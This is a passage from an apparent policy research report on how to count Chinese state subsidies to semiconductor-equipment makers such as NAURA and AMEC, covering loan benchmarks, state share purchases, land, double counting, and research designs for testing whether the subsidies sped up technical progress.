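The table applies this to a loan of 1 billion yuan at 2 percent, a rate within the range NAURA pays on its long-term loans. The 3.0 percent market rate is China's one-year lending benchmark in March 2026. The other market rates are assumptions.

| Market rate | What it represents | Subsidy per year |
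|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | What a very safe borrower might pay | 2 million yuan |
| 3.0% | China's one-year lending benchmark | 10 million yuan |
| 4.0% | The benchmark plus 1 point for risk | 20 million yuan |
| 6.0% | The benchmark plus 3 points for risk | 40 million yuan |

The loan is the same in every row, but the result varies twentyfold. Even the highest figure is 4 percent of the sum lent, because the company has to repay the rest. Counting whole loans as subsidies would therefore be a serious mistake.

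#### The dispute over China's benchmark

The OECD estimates the interest rate each borrower would pay on the market, given its finances, and compares it with the rate the borrower actually pays. For Chinese companies, it appears to start from the one-year lending benchmark, which banks use to price loans. Li (2026) argues in *China Subsidy Estimates Depend on an Interest-Rate Yardstick* that this makes Chinese subsidies look too large, because the comparison for banks in OECD countries starts from the lower rates at which banks lend to each other. Li works at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute.

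About 49 percent of new yuan loans in March 2026 had rates below the lending benchmark. These loans were probably not all industrial policy. Li also recalculated the subsidy for 147 large listed Chinese companies from 2019 to 2024, changing only the base rate. The total was 5.65 times as large with the lending benchmark as with the interbank rate, and 16.68 times as large as with government bond yields.

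These ratios exaggerate the effect on the OECD's results, as Li partly acknowledges, because the test leaves out the extra interest that a risky borrower would pay. In the example above, raising the market rate from 2.2 to 3.0 percent makes the subsidy five times as large. If both market rates include another percentage point for risk, the subsidy rises only from 12 million to 20 million yuan.

Government bond yields are also a poor benchmark for an equipment maker, since no company is as safe a borrower as the state. State banks dominate lending in China, so all Chinese lending rates may be too low. Rhodium Group notes that American and European investigators use foreign benchmarks for this reason. A new study should report its results for at least two base rates and add the same allowance for risk to each.

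The choice of benchmark matters less for NAURA than Li's ratios suggest. The company's long-term debt averaged about 10.2 billion yuan in 2025, using the midpoint between its start-of-year and year-end debt. If NAURA paid about 2.3 percent interest on average, it saved roughly 0.07 billion yuan compared with borrowing at the lending benchmark. With a gap of 3 percentage points, the saving would be 0.30 billion yuan, or 0.43 billion if calculated from the higher year-end debt.

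The formula does not work if no private bank would have lent to the company at any interest rate, which could be true of a lithography start-up with no sales. The state lender is then taking much the same risk as a shareholder, and the study should estimate how much of the loan the lender could expect to lose.

### State share purchases

For shares, the subsidy is the part of a normal return that the state gives up:

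subsidy per year = amount invested × (return a private investor would require − return earned)

This follows the OECD's idea of "below-market equity", which *China's semiconductor subsidies in comparative perspective* (Sauvage and Steidl, 2022) describes as state investment in companies whose returns are consistently below what private investors would demand. Under WTO law, the test is instead whether the state overpaid on the day of the purchase. Some popular totals include the entire purchase. The table shows how much the results differ if a state fund buys new shares for 1 billion yuan.

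| Method | Assumption | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Price on the day | A private investor would have paid 1 billion | None |
| Price on the day | A private investor would have paid 900 million | 100 million yuan, once |
| Yearly shortfall | Required return 8%, earned 4% | 40 million yuan a year |
| Yearly shortfall | Required return 10%, earned 4% | 60 million yuan a year |
| Yearly shortfall | Required return 15%, earned 4% | 110 million yuan a year |
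| Whole purchase | All state share purchases are subsidies | 1 billion yuan, once |

Counting the whole purchase as a subsidy treats the shares as worthless, although the state can later sell them. At a shortfall of 60 million yuan a year, the subsidy would take almost 17 years to reach 1 billion yuan.

The yearly shortfall has a different weakness because it can count ordinary investment in young companies as a subsidy. These companies often lose money for years, and private investors accept this in the hope of a large gain. If a start-up's return were −10 percent and investors required 15 percent, the formula would give a subsidy of 250 million yuan a year, even if a private investor would have made the same deal. AMEC's first American investor waited 14 years for its stock-market listing. For companies like this, a study should calculate the return over at least ten years and treat any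 earlier result as provisional.

If a state fund sells its shares in a company at a large profit, the formula shows no subsidy, even if the company had no other source of money when the fund invested. Rhodium Group argues that China's government guidance funds can have effects like a subsidy's even when they invest on market terms, because they provide so much capital and private investors follow them. A study should therefore publish two totals, one for all the money the state provided and one for the subsidy in it.

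The subsidy total for chipmaking equipment depends heavily on how share purchases are counted. Ebrahimi estimates that state investors bought $5.93 billion of new shares from 2021 to 2023, and that the government gave $1.65 billion in grants and tax credits. Counting the share purchases in full gives a total of $7.6 billion. Another method counts only the shortfall in returns. If the shares earned 6 percentage points a year less than private investors would require, starting in the year of purchase, the shortfall over the three years would be about $0.8 billion and the total about $2.5 billion. If all the purchases were on market terms, only the $1.65 billion in grants and tax credits would count as subsidies.

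State investors do not always offer better terms than the market. Rhodium cites OECD research finding that Chinese companies with state investors get about as much below-market equity, on average, as similar companies in OECD countries. China's total below-market equity is probably much larger because far more of its companies have state investors.

### Cheap land and other inputs

The same logic applies to anything a company buys from the state:

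subsidy = quantity bought × (market price − price paid)

Chinese chipmakers have bought land for less than a third of its value, according to OECD findings cited in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *U.S. Needs Greater Semiconductor Manufacturing Incentives* (2020). A company that paid 100 million yuan for land worth 300 million would get a 200 million yuan subsidy. The study could count that amount once or spread it over the life of the lease.

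The market price of land is hard to establish because Chinese cities sell land cheaply to industry in general. Residential land cost about ten times as much as industrial land in 2019, according to research cited by Rhodium. If an equipment maker paid 100 million yuan for its site, the estimated subsidy might be zero compared with what neighbouring factories paid, but 900 million yuan compared with the price of residential land. The neighbouring factories are the better benchmark for whether the state favoured this company. Residential prices show at most how much the city favours industry over other uses, and they exaggerate even that, because a city could not sell all its industrial land to housing developers at those prices.

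The OECD has not estimated subsidies from cheap land because it lacks the data and a reliable method. A first study of equipment makers could also leave out energy. China's energy subsidies for industry are close to the OECD average, according to Rhodium, and assembling machines surely takes much less electricity than running a fab.

Cheap parts and materials from state-owned suppliers could matter more. *Quantifying the Role of State Enterprises in Industrial Subsidies* (Matsumoto, Papazian and Sauvage, 2024) treats state companies as providers of subsidies when they sell inputs below market prices or lend money below market rates. To detect underpriced parts, a study would need the prices other customers paid for the same parts, which companies rarely publish.

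### Support that arrives through fabs

A subsidised fab can buy more machines, so some of its support reaches equipment makers as sales. In ChinaTalk, Ebrahimi estimates this "subsidized demand" with a simple formula:

subsidised demand = fab's subsidies × capital spending ÷ total spending

If a fab gets 1 billion yuan in subsidies and 60 percent of its spending is on buildings and machines, that share of the subsidy is 600 million yuan. But much of that money never reaches a Chinese equipment maker. Machines make up about 75 percent of the cost of a fab, and Chinese firms supply about 35 percent of the machines Chinese fabs buy. If both figures apply to this fab and the 35 percent is a share of spending, Chinese equipment makers receive about 158 million yuan of the subsidy.

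Even that is revenue, from which the equipment makers must cover the cost of building the machines. At NAURA's gross margin of about 40 percent, they would gain 63 million yuan before research and other overheads. The gain would be smaller if the fab would have bought some of the machines without a subsidy. Rules that push fabs to buy Chinese machines would increase the gain without extra payment from the state.

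Ebrahimi's list of 17 customers is also a weak basis for this calculation. It includes chip designers such as Allwinner and Goodix, which do not run fabs, and leaves out the memory-chip makers YMTC and CXMT, which are major buyers of equipment. A better study would start with the companies that order machines.

Subsidies that reach equipment makers through fabs should have their own line in the results. A total for the whole chip industry already includes the fab's 1 billion yuan, so adding the equipment makers' share would count that share twice.

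### What earlier counts found

| Count | Companies and years | Support counted | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | 21 chip companies worldwide, 2014–2018 | Grants, tax breaks, cheap loans, below-market equity | Over $50 billion |
| OECD, 2026 | Large manufacturers in 15 industries, 2005–2024 | Grants, tax breaks, cheap loans | $108 billion in 2024 |
| CSIS | China's whole economy, 2019 | Industrial policy spending | $248 billion |
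| Ebrahimi | Chinese equipment makers, 2021–2023 | Grants, tax credits, full value of state share purchases | $7.6 billion |
| Rhodium Group | China's whole economy, various years | Other researchers' estimates for each form | No single total |

The OECD's 2019 study, *Measuring distortions in international markets*, is the best-known count of subsidies to the chip industry, but it does not directly measure subsidies to makers of chipmaking equipment. None of the 21 companies listed in Sauvage and Steidl's slides is an equipment maker. The four from China (SMIC, Hua Hong, JCET and Tsinghua Unigroup) make, package or design chips.

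The study shows that subsidy totals depend heavily on whether they include below-market finance. SMIC's support was worth more than 40 percent of its revenue, as TechNode (2019) reported, but grants, tax breaks and similar support came to less than 7 percent. Most of the rest must have been below-market loans and equity. Chinese companies received 86 percent of the below-market equity in the sample.

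Reports of the study's loan figures are easy to misread. TechNode writes that Tsinghua Unigroup received $3.14 billion in below-market loans and SMIC $695 million. If the study used the OECD's current formula, these are estimates of the interest the companies saved, and the loans themselves were much larger.

The OECD has since built a database called MAGIC, which covers large manufacturers in many industries. In the OECD's 2025 report, the typical company's subsidies were worth less than 1 percent of its revenue in a year. Subsidies exceeded 15 percent of revenue in only 75 cases, about 80 percent of which involved Chinese companies. In the OECD's 2026 results, subsidies to Chinese chip companies reached nearly 10 percent of revenue in 2021 and 2022, while the worldwide average for the industry since 2005 was just over 2 percent.

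These results do not show that Chinese support has fallen since SMIC's 40 percent, because the 10 percent is an average for several companies and MAGIC does not yet include below-market equity. The OECD is working on adding such equity, but its absence is a large gap for an industry that gets so much state money through share purchases.

Equipment makers are probably missing from MAGIC's chip figures as well. The database includes only the largest companies in each industry, and the industrial code it uses for semiconductors covers electronic components, not machinery. The figures for chip companies may be a poor guide to equipment makers, because smaller companies tend to get more subsidies relative to their revenue. NAURA's 6 to 7 percent in 2025 is below the 10 percent for chip companies in 2021 and 2022, but NAURA is the largest Chinese equipment maker and the years differ.

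Zhu and Guo, researchers in China, dispute the OECD's account in *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China's Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated* (2026). They studied more than 5,300 listed companies and argue that profits, cash flow and share issues, rather than cheap credit, increasingly drive China's new industries. NAURA's large sales revenue is consistent with this. But share issues are an alternative to state support only if the buyers are private, and in Ebrahimi's data the state bought more than half of equipment makers' new shares each year.

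The CSIS estimate, equal to 1.73 percent of GDP in 2019, is much larger because it covers China's entire economy. It still helps show how much estimates of one form of support can differ. CSIS valued the subsidy from cheap land at 206 billion yuan, or 0.21 percent of GDP, while the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had earlier estimated it at more than 1 percent of GDP from 2010 to 2015. Rhodium says that land subsidies shrank relative to GDP over time, which explains some of the gap. Different assumptions about the market price could explain more of it.

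Rhodium brings the estimates together and adds forms of help that WTO rules barely cover. One example is the belief that the state would rescue a company if it failed, which lets the company borrow more cheaply. Another is selective enforcement of regulations. These could matter to equipment makers, but nobody has a convincing way to estimate their value in yuan for an individual company.

The choice of years also affects comparisons between countries. Tom's Hardware reports a count of chip support from 2014 to 2023 in which South Korea came second with $55 billion, behind China. That period ends before the Big Fund's third phase and most payments under the American CHIPS Act of 2022. The OECD's *Recent trends in semiconductor subsidies* reports that chip subsidies have grown faster than chip companies' revenue since at least 2020, so a total that stops in 2023 is out of date.

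### Where a count can go wrong

State money often passes through several funds before it reaches a company. The Big Fund's third phase invests through smaller funds such as Guotou Jixin, so adding their sizes to its own would count some money twice. Local funds add further layers. Sauvage and Steidl trace the ownership of one SMIC fab in Beijing back to the finance ministry and the city government through a complicated network of funds and companies. The safest rule is to record money only when it reaches the equipment maker.

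This rule also excludes money that funds announce but never pay. *Financing Technological Innovation in China* (Li and Ban, 2025) gives the "target capital" of all guidance funds as $1.78 trillion, but a footnote calls the same sum, 13 trillion yuan, "accumulated capital". Confirmed contributions were only 6.5 trillion yuan in 2022, according to Pan and colleagues. Some of the difference is probably money that nobody has paid in, though the funds may also have grown since 2022.

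Some funds have both state and private investors. If the state supplies 60 percent of a fund that buys 1 billion yuan of a company's shares, 600 million of that is state money and 400 million is private. But the state may also have promised to absorb the private investors' first losses, and the company might not have received the 400 million without that guarantee. A study should record the 400 million as private and estimate the value of the guarantee separately.

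Government budgets don't include the money that state-owned companies put into guidance funds. A count limited to the central government could also miss most grants. According to Rhodium, the train maker CRRC received only 3 percent of its 2022 grants from the central government and another 3 percent from provinces, with the rest coming from lower-level governments.

#### Unlisted companies

Leaving out unlisted companies would exclude SMEE and SiCarrier. Ebrahimi's method applies listed companies' average ratios to unlisted ones, which can give a reasonable total if the two groups are similar. They probably aren't similar in lithography, because a company that spends years on a machine it cannot yet sell should have more grants and fewer tax breaks relative to its revenue than a profitable maker of etching machines.

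A study should therefore give a range for unlisted companies and keep it separate from the data from accounts. The low end would include only payments that researchers can document. Researchers could base the high end on the most heavily subsidised listed companies, or on the early accounts of companies that have since listed.

#### Companies that make other products

NAURA recognised 1.21 billion yuan of grants in 2025. If chipmaking equipment makes up about 75 percent of its sales, splitting the grants in proportion to sales would assign about 0.91 billion yuan to that equipment. The true amount could be higher if governments care more about chips than solar cells. A study should use the purpose of each grant where a company publishes it, and split only the other grants in proportion to sales.

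Mergers can also cause double counting. NAURA took control of Kingsemi in 2025, and NAURA's accounts include Kingsemi's grants from then on. From the takeover date, a dataset that lists both companies must either subtract Kingsemi's grants from NAURA's or stop counting Kingsemi separately.

### The dataset a new study would need

The study should cover every significant Chinese maker of front-end equipment, listed or not. The core would be NAURA, AMEC, Piotech, Hwatsing, Kingsemi, ACM Research's Shanghai subsidiary and the inspection firm Skyverse. The study also needs SMEE, SiCarrier and Aishengna to cover lithography. Suppliers of critical parts, such as light sources and optics, should form a separate group. The dataset should exclude chip packaging companies such as Tianshui Huatian.

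The count should also include two comparison groups. Data on the Chinese chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong, YMTC and CXMT would show how much support reaches equipment makers through fabs. Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron also get tax breaks and grants, so applying the same formulas to them would show how much more support China's equipment makers receive.

The dataset should run from 2010 to the latest accounts. That covers four years before the Big Fund began and more than a decade after, including years before and after the American equipment controls of 2022. Companies founded after 2010 would enter in their first year.

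The data should be in two linked tables. One would have a row for each payment, loan or share purchase, showing its date, payer, recipient and source document. The other would have a row for each company in each year, showing its revenue, profit, research spending, capital spending, debt and sales of chipmaking equipment. Researchers could then change a benchmark rate and recalculate every total without collecting the data again.

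| Support | What to record | Best sources | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Cash received, paying authority, purpose | Annual reports, prospectuses | Totals for listed companies, but fewer purposes than before |
| Tax breaks | Taxable profit, rate paid, extra deductions, refunds | Tax notes in company accounts | Good data for listed companies |
| Loans | Average debt, lender, interest rate, length, guarantees | Company accounts, bond documents | Amounts for listed companies, rates for some |
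| State share purchases | Price, number of new shares, investors, guarantees | Prospectuses, business registries, investors' accounts | Good data for listed companies, partial data for others |
| Land | Area, price, prices of similar sites nearby | Land-sale notices, company accounts | Uneven data that takes much work to collect |
| Sales to fabs | Buyer, machine, price, competing bids | Tender records, sales to related companies | Only what fabs and equipment makers publish |

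The count should also record each payment's purpose, such as research, a new factory or general costs. It could use the classification in the OECD's *Government support in industrial sectors* (2023), which sorts support by how the state provides it, for example as cash or forgone tax, and by what the support first pays for, such as labour, land or knowledge. MAGIC does not separate research support from support for new factories, so a study that did would add something new.

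Prospectuses are the best source for companies that have recently listed, and may give the prices of earlier share issues. If private investors bought shares in the same round and on the same terms as a state fund, the fund probably paid a market price. If only state investors took part, the study would need another benchmark.

For unlisted companies, researchers would have to combine business registries with the accounts of any listed shareholders. Tender records can show which machines a fab bought and whether a Chinese company won despite bidding more than a foreign one. But fabs have good reason to keep such orders quiet, so published tenders are unlikely to be representative of all purchases.

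Listed companies now give less detail about individual grants, and the OECD reports that the accounts of large unlisted state companies are getting harder to find. The OECD could not estimate subsidies to Chinese aerospace companies for 2024 because three of the largest no longer publish accounts online. Researchers should therefore begin by saving old annual reports and local documents, especially those that name the machine or component a grant paid for.

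Outsiders could use what is still public to build good yearly totals of grants and tax breaks for the listed equipment makers. They could also estimate the subsidy in those companies' loans within a range and document many of the state's share purchases. For SMEE and SiCarrier, they could establish little more than the minimum amount that state shareholders have put in.

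## How to tell whether subsidies speed up technical progress

Counting the subsidies would show how much Chinese equipment makers received, but not what they would have built without the money. Existing studies do not settle this, and none is specific to equipment makers. Among listed Chinese companies in general, grants were associated with slightly lower productivity, while several Chinese studies conclude that the Big Fund made chip companies more innovative. Equipment makers' recent gains also have other possible causes, above all the export controls that pushed Chinese fabs towards domestic suppliers. A better study would follow each type of machine until fabs accept it, and compare companies that lost state support with similar ones that kept it.

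### The problem of cause

The effect of a subsidy is the difference between what a company achieved with it and what it would have achieved without it. Researchers can't observe the second outcome, so they estimate it from companies that weren't subsidized. The estimate is misleading if the state chose to subsidize unusually strong or weak companies.

Suppose a subsidised company needs five years to get a fab to accept its etching machine, and an unsubsidised one needs six. The one-year difference is the subsidy's effect only if the subsidised company would also have needed six years without the money. If the state picked that company because its prototype already worked, it might have needed only five years anyway, and the subsidy would have saved no time. If the state rescued a struggling company that would have needed eight years, the subsidy saved three.

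China offers examples of both. AMEC already had investors and almost a decade of development behind it when the Big Fund bought a stake. The Wuhan city government backed Hongxin, a would-be rival to TSMC that failed even though it had hired one of Taiwan's best-known chip engineers, Fortune reports.

The measured effect of a subsidy can depend on which companies are compared. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) describes conflicting findings on Innofund, a Chinese grant programme for small technology companies. One team matched companies that received grants with similar ones that did not, and found that the grants increased patents, exports and sales of new products. Another team used the programme's internal records to compare companies just above and just below the cut-off for a grant, and found no improvement in patenting, survival or access to venture capital. Matching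 can only account for differences that appear in the data, and officials may have had other information about which applicants were promising.

State investors can also pick companies that look weak. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that state venture funds tend to back AI companies that have produced less software than those private investors choose, but that the state-backed companies then grow faster. The money may have helped them, but a company that starts with very little output can also show high growth rates just by catching up.

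### Studies of state grants

Branstetter, Li and Ren carried out the largest study of grants to listed Chinese companies. They collected about 500,000 grant records from company reports for 2007 to 2018 and used language software and manual checks to sort them by purpose. They estimated each company's total factor productivity, which is how much it sells relative to the staff, assets and materials it uses, compared with other companies in its industry.

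Less productive companies got slightly more money. A company whose productivity doubled could expect an estimated 3 percent less in grants the following year. Productivity also fell slightly after the grants arrived. A company whose grants were twice as high for three years in a row was about 2 percent less productive at the end. Grants described as support for research and innovation had no clear effect on productivity or research spending.

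One possible reason is that companies treat grants as general income. Branstetter and colleagues interviewed consultants and managers in three eastern cities, who said that companies increasingly hire agents to find subsidy programmes and fill in the forms in return for a share of the money. The company may then carry on with its existing plans.

These results are a poor guide to equipment makers. The study covers only grants, which at equipment makers are much smaller than state share purchases, by Ebrahimi's count. It also follows each company for only about two years after a grant. An equipment maker that hires 300 engineers to develop a machine it will sell in six years looks less productive the whole time, even if the machine is excellent. Finally, the study presents its analysis as largely descriptive, because companies in trouble may both attract grants and have falling productivity.

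Branstetter and Li (2022), in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, came closer to testing one policy. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in companies affected by a policy with the change in other companies over the same period. According to a summary by SCCEI, the companies in the programme spent more on research relative to their size, but their patents and productivity did not clearly improve. They also did not necessarily get more money in total, only a larger share of it for innovation. The study is therefore better evidence about relabelling support than about increasing or cutting it.

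The answer also depends on which outcome researchers measure. Howell (2017), in *Picking ‘winners’ in China*, found that subsidies led companies in higher-technology industries to innovate more but made their economic performance worse. The effect on innovation matters more to a government trying to slow China's equipment makers, because Beijing may be willing to pay for an unprofitable company if its machines work.

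### Studies of the Big Fund and other state investors

Chinese studies of the Big Fund are more favourable. *Research on the innovation incentive effect of the National Industrial Investment Fund* compares listed chip companies from 2009 to 2021 and accounts for differences in when the fund invested in them. It reports that companies innovated more after the fund invested, and that the increase was mainly in innovation with real technical content. It attributes the increase to easier access to finance and closer supervision of managers.

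*Can Industrial Investment Funds Incentivize Corporate Technological Innovation?* (2024) finds that the Big Fund improved the quality of innovation, especially at young and small companies. *"Corner Overtaking"* (2024) finds a rise in total factor productivity, whereas Branstetter and colleagues found that it fell slightly after grants.

The two sets of results can both be right. A fund that owns shares can choose companies carefully and monitor them, while grants go to nearly every listed company in China. But the favourable results may also reflect selection, if the Big Fund bought into companies that were about to do well. The two 2024 studies treat the fund's creation in 2014 as a natural experiment, but the government launched Made in China 2025 a year later, so chip companies could have changed for reasons unrelated to the fund.

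The data also stop too early to show much about chipmaking equipment. CSET reports that the state invested in equipment makers mainly through the Big Fund's second phase, which began in 2019. The data in one of these studies end in 2020 and those in another end in 2021, before most of those investments could have produced a machine that a customer had accepted, and before the American equipment controls of October 2022.

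#### A shift from grants to shares

A newer study of state investors in general, *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026), uses a more convincing source of variation. It examines a 2014 budget law that made it harder for Chinese cities to pay subsidies. The law most affected the cities that had relied most on subsidies, and those cities moved further towards buying shares in companies. They ended up with fewer new companies, but the new companies started with more capital. Patents and citations rose more there than in other cities, and private venture investment increased too.

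This suggests that the form of state support can matter as much as the amount. If foreign pressure led Beijing to replace grants with share purchases, the support might even become more effective. But the study measures whole cities and all industries, so it can't show whether a particular equipment maker benefited.

State funds also tend to invest when an industry is in trouble. Chen, Gong and Li (2026) found in *Industrial policy in a new era* that state venture funds kept investing in the manufacturing industries that American tariffs targeted in 2018 and 2019, while private capital generally withdrew. If state funds did the same after the 2022 equipment controls, a simple comparison could not separate the effects of the money from those of the controls.

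#### Funds that never invested

Researchers can also go wrong by assuming that an announced fund has raised or invested money. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, Wei, Ang and Jia examined 1,849 guidance funds that existed by 2021. Only 26 percent had raised their target amount, and only 34 percent had made any investment. Their database may miss some deals, but the shortfall is too large for missing deals to explain most of it.

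The interviews suggest this is because leading private investors can raise money without accepting the state's conditions, poorer provinces have few promising companies, and new local leaders often neglect the funds their predecessors set up. The Big Fund did much better, raising 139 billion yuan in its first phase against a target of 120 billion.

Wei and colleagues measured money raised and invested, not technical progress. The government's scoring system for the funds is also a poor measure of progress. Half of the score depends on policy goals such as attracting private capital and investing in favoured industries, so a fund could score well before any of its companies had a working product.

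### Learning from production

There is a good theoretical reason to expect subsidies to speed up progress in chips. Manufacturers get better with practice, so a subsidy that increases production today also lowers costs later. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, estimate a learning rate of about 22 percent for chip manufacturing, based on data from 2004 to 2019. In the usual definition, this means that the cost of making a chip falls by 22 percent each time total past production doubles:

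cost after *n* doublings = starting cost × 0.78ⁿ

After three doublings, when a fab has made eight times as many chips, the cost would be about 47 percent of its starting level. A company that can afford to sell at a loss reaches that cost sooner.

The estimate is for chipmakers. Equipment makers learn mainly from trials in working fabs, and a research grant can't provide those trials unless a fab agrees to take part. Guaranteed orders may therefore help an equipment maker more than a grant of the same value.

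Goldberg and colleagues also found that knowledge spreads strongly across borders. They found no country other than the United States that built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. In their view, this explains why China has had more trouble reaching the frontier than other Asian economies with similar policies, which were American allies and so had better access to foreign technology.

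The paper does not yet simulate how the industry would have developed with smaller subsidies. Its model also infers subsidies indirectly, from production being cheaper in one country than in another after allowing for known causes. Some other national advantage could be responsible for that difference. So the paper gives a reason why subsidies could work, but does not estimate how much they sped up China's technical progress.

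### Other explanations for the recent gains

#### Export controls

CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls got Chinese fabs to buy domestic equipment, which years of state funding had failed to do. The Chinese government supported its equipment makers from 2014, but before the controls tightened they supplied only about 10 to 15 percent of the domestic market because fabs preferred foreign machines. Their share then rose to 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. NAURA reportedly supplies 60 percent of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces that SMIC uses to make 28-nanometre chips.

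Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, an American maker of inspection equipment, funded an earlier CSIS report that made the same argument. Both sell the kind of machines that the controls restrict, so they have a financial interest in the argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

Estimates differ on how suddenly the domestic share rose. 周 and 李 (2026), analysts at a Chinese brokerage, estimate that it rose from 13 percent in 2017 to 20 percent in 2024, and expected 22 percent for 2025. That is an average gain of one percentage point a year up to 2024 and two points in 2025, whereas the CSIS figures show a gain of ten points in 2025 alone. The two estimates probably count different machines or count them differently. If the analysts are right, there was no sudden jump to attribute to the controls.

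The main reply to CSIS is that Beijing had a plan for domestic equipment by 2006 and was buying stakes in equipment makers years before the 2022 controls. Many machines that fabs bought after 2022 must have been in development before the controls. Without those earlier subsidies, fabs that lost access to American machines might have found no usable Chinese ones. So the controls could have increased sales of machines that the subsidies had helped create.

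The controls have also set China back. CSIS itself says they have effectively kept Chinese fabs from making chips more advanced than 7 nanometres. Chinese equipment makers also lose access to foreign parts, and fabs have fewer advanced machines to run alongside the Chinese ones. The controls can explain little of the 9.8 percent fall in China's chip output in 2022, which CSIS cites as an early effect, because they began only that October.

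Part of the disagreement comes from treating higher sales as technical progress. A fab that can't buy an American machine may accept a Chinese one it would have rejected before. This immediately raises Chinese toolmakers' share of the domestic market, even if their machines are no better. Trials and customer feedback may improve the machines later, but researchers would have to measure that separately, using performance data.

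#### Requirements to buy Chinese machines

Beijing has reportedly told companies to buy Chinese equipment even where foreign machines are better, as in the unwritten guidance that Triolo describes. Like the controls, these requirements give Chinese equipment makers orders and trials that they couldn't otherwise have won.

Looking at who replaced the American suppliers can separate the effect of the controls from that of the requirement to buy Chinese equipment. CSIS reports that Chinese fabs turned to suppliers from third countries, such as Japan, as well as to domestic ones. Fear of losing American machines gives a fab a reason to buy from third countries, but a requirement to buy Chinese does not. If Japanese and Chinese suppliers both gain where American sales fall, the controls are probably the main cause. If Chinese suppliers gain while all foreign suppliers lose sales, the requirement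 is the better explanation.

#### Hired engineers and copied designs

Some of the progress could have come from experienced people and foreign designs rather than subsidies, as the careers of AMEC's founder and the former ASML engineers in Chinese lithography suggest.

Lerner, Narain and colleagues (2026) found in *Chinese Sputnik Moments?* that fewer than one in ten Chinese patents in critical technologies involved an inventor with American experience or training. This is some evidence against giving too much weight to experience gained abroad. But the figure covers many industries and leaves out people who worked only in the Netherlands or Japan. A single senior engineer who knows how a good machine works can also direct a large team whose members are named on most of the patents.

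Subsidies can also help a company hire engineers and copy foreign technology. A state-backed company can offer higher salaries, buy more foreign machines to take apart and spend longer trying to reproduce them. A study would need to establish whether the company could have done so with less state money.

#### The timing of state support

If money were the main cause of technical progress, progress should roughly follow the amount of support, after some delay. RAND, an American research organisation, reports that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement across the Chinese economy have levelled off or fallen since peaking around 2022. Chinese equipment makers kept gaining customers during that time. This is only weak evidence that demand mattered more than money, because support for the chip industry may not have followed the wider trend, and money spent before 2022 may have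 contributed a lot to machines sold in 2025.

### Lithography and etching

Lithography and etching are the best comparison available within the industry. Beijing wants domestic machines for both, but China has about a tenth of the world market for etching and cleaning machines and almost none of the lithography market. A lack of official interest can't explain the difference. Bloomberg's *China’s $50 Billion Chip Fund Switches Tack to Fight US Curbs* (2025) reports that the Big Fund's third phase plans to invest in lithography and to hold its investments for longer than earlier phases did.

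| Explanation | What it would predict | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| State money | Similar progress with similar support | Unclear, because lithography firms publish too little |
| Export controls create demand | The largest gains where foreign machines are hardest to get | Badly for EUV, which China has never been able to buy |
| Purchase requirements | Gains where a usable Chinese machine exists | Well |
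| Hired engineers | Gains where Chinese firms hired experienced people | Well for AMEC, less well so far for EUV |

Demand seems to speed up improvement only once a company has a product that nearly works. Chinese fabs, for example, have had no legal way to buy an EUV machine, so a Chinese supplier would have eager customers. That demand has not produced a Chinese EUV machine, because a fab cannot give useful feedback on a machine that does not yet print chips.

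The most important difference between EUV and etching machines is probably technical. An EUV machine needs light sources, mirrors and precise positioning systems that only a few suppliers can make. Etching machines are also hard to build, but their makers have more alternatives for parts. A fab also uses many etching machines for different steps, so a new supplier can start with an easy step and move on to harder ones.

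China's weakness in lithography helps its etching firms, because multipatterning, the substitute for EUV, adds etching and deposition steps. 周 and 李 cite multipatterning as one reason fabs need more machines as chips become more advanced. Some of the growth in etching therefore results from the failure in lithography, so the two industries are not independent enough for a clean comparison.

Comparing etching with lithography shows that state support doesn't guarantee quick success. It doesn't show that subsidies caused the success in etching, or that support was useless in lithography, since China might have had no lithography industry without it. To learn more, researchers would need to know how much support each received and when.

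#### The EUV prototype

Several of the possible causes of technical progress were present in China's reported EUV prototype. According to CSIS, scientists built it in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen. The team reportedly consisted of former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand.

State money was presumably necessary, because few private investors would pay for a secret project with no early sales. But it might have achieved very little without the engineers and the foreign parts. Cutting the budget, preventing the hiring or blocking the parts could each have delayed the prototype, and one successful prototype isn't enough to tell which would have delayed it most. A single success is also a poor basis for judging subsidies in general, because outsiders rarely hear about projects that produce nothing.

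### A study that would settle more

Researchers would need to start with the payment records from a full subsidy count and add what happened to each machine. The best unit of study is a product line, such as one company's etching machines for memory chips. NAURA makes many kinds of equipment, so its total sales could rise even if a heavily subsidised new machine failed.

The study should include lines that companies abandoned and companies that closed. Leaving them out would make subsidies look more effective than they were, because the listed firms that publish good accounts are mostly survivors.

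#### What to measure

| Outcome | What to record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance by fabs | Dates of the first trial, first order and first repeat order | Fabs may have to buy the machine |
| Sales | Revenue from each type of machine, inside and outside China | Guaranteed orders raise sales without better technology |
| Performance | Wafers per hour, time out of service, precision and faulty chips | Companies publish their best results |

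The first repeat order is the most useful milestone. A fab may buy one machine to please an official, but it has more reason to buy a second if the first worked. If fabs are required to buy the machines, researchers should also check whether the fab moved the machine from easy production steps to harder ones.

Machine performance is the outcome closest to technical progress, and it should be measured against the best foreign machine on sale that year. A Chinese machine that improves by 20 percent while its foreign rival improves by 30 percent has fallen further behind. Much of the performance data would have to come from fab engineers or confidential industry surveys.

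Patents are a weaker measure of technical progress, because a patent doesn't show that a machine works. But Lerner and colleagues found no decline in the quality of Chinese patents in critical technologies relative to American ones, so patent data are still worth collecting for very young companies that have nothing else to measure.

#### Finding a fair comparison

Each supported product line needs a comparison with a similar Chinese line that got less support or got it later. The two should be for the same type of machine and the same generation of chips. Export controls then affect both in much the same way and mostly drop out of the comparison:

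effect = change in the supported group − change in the comparison group

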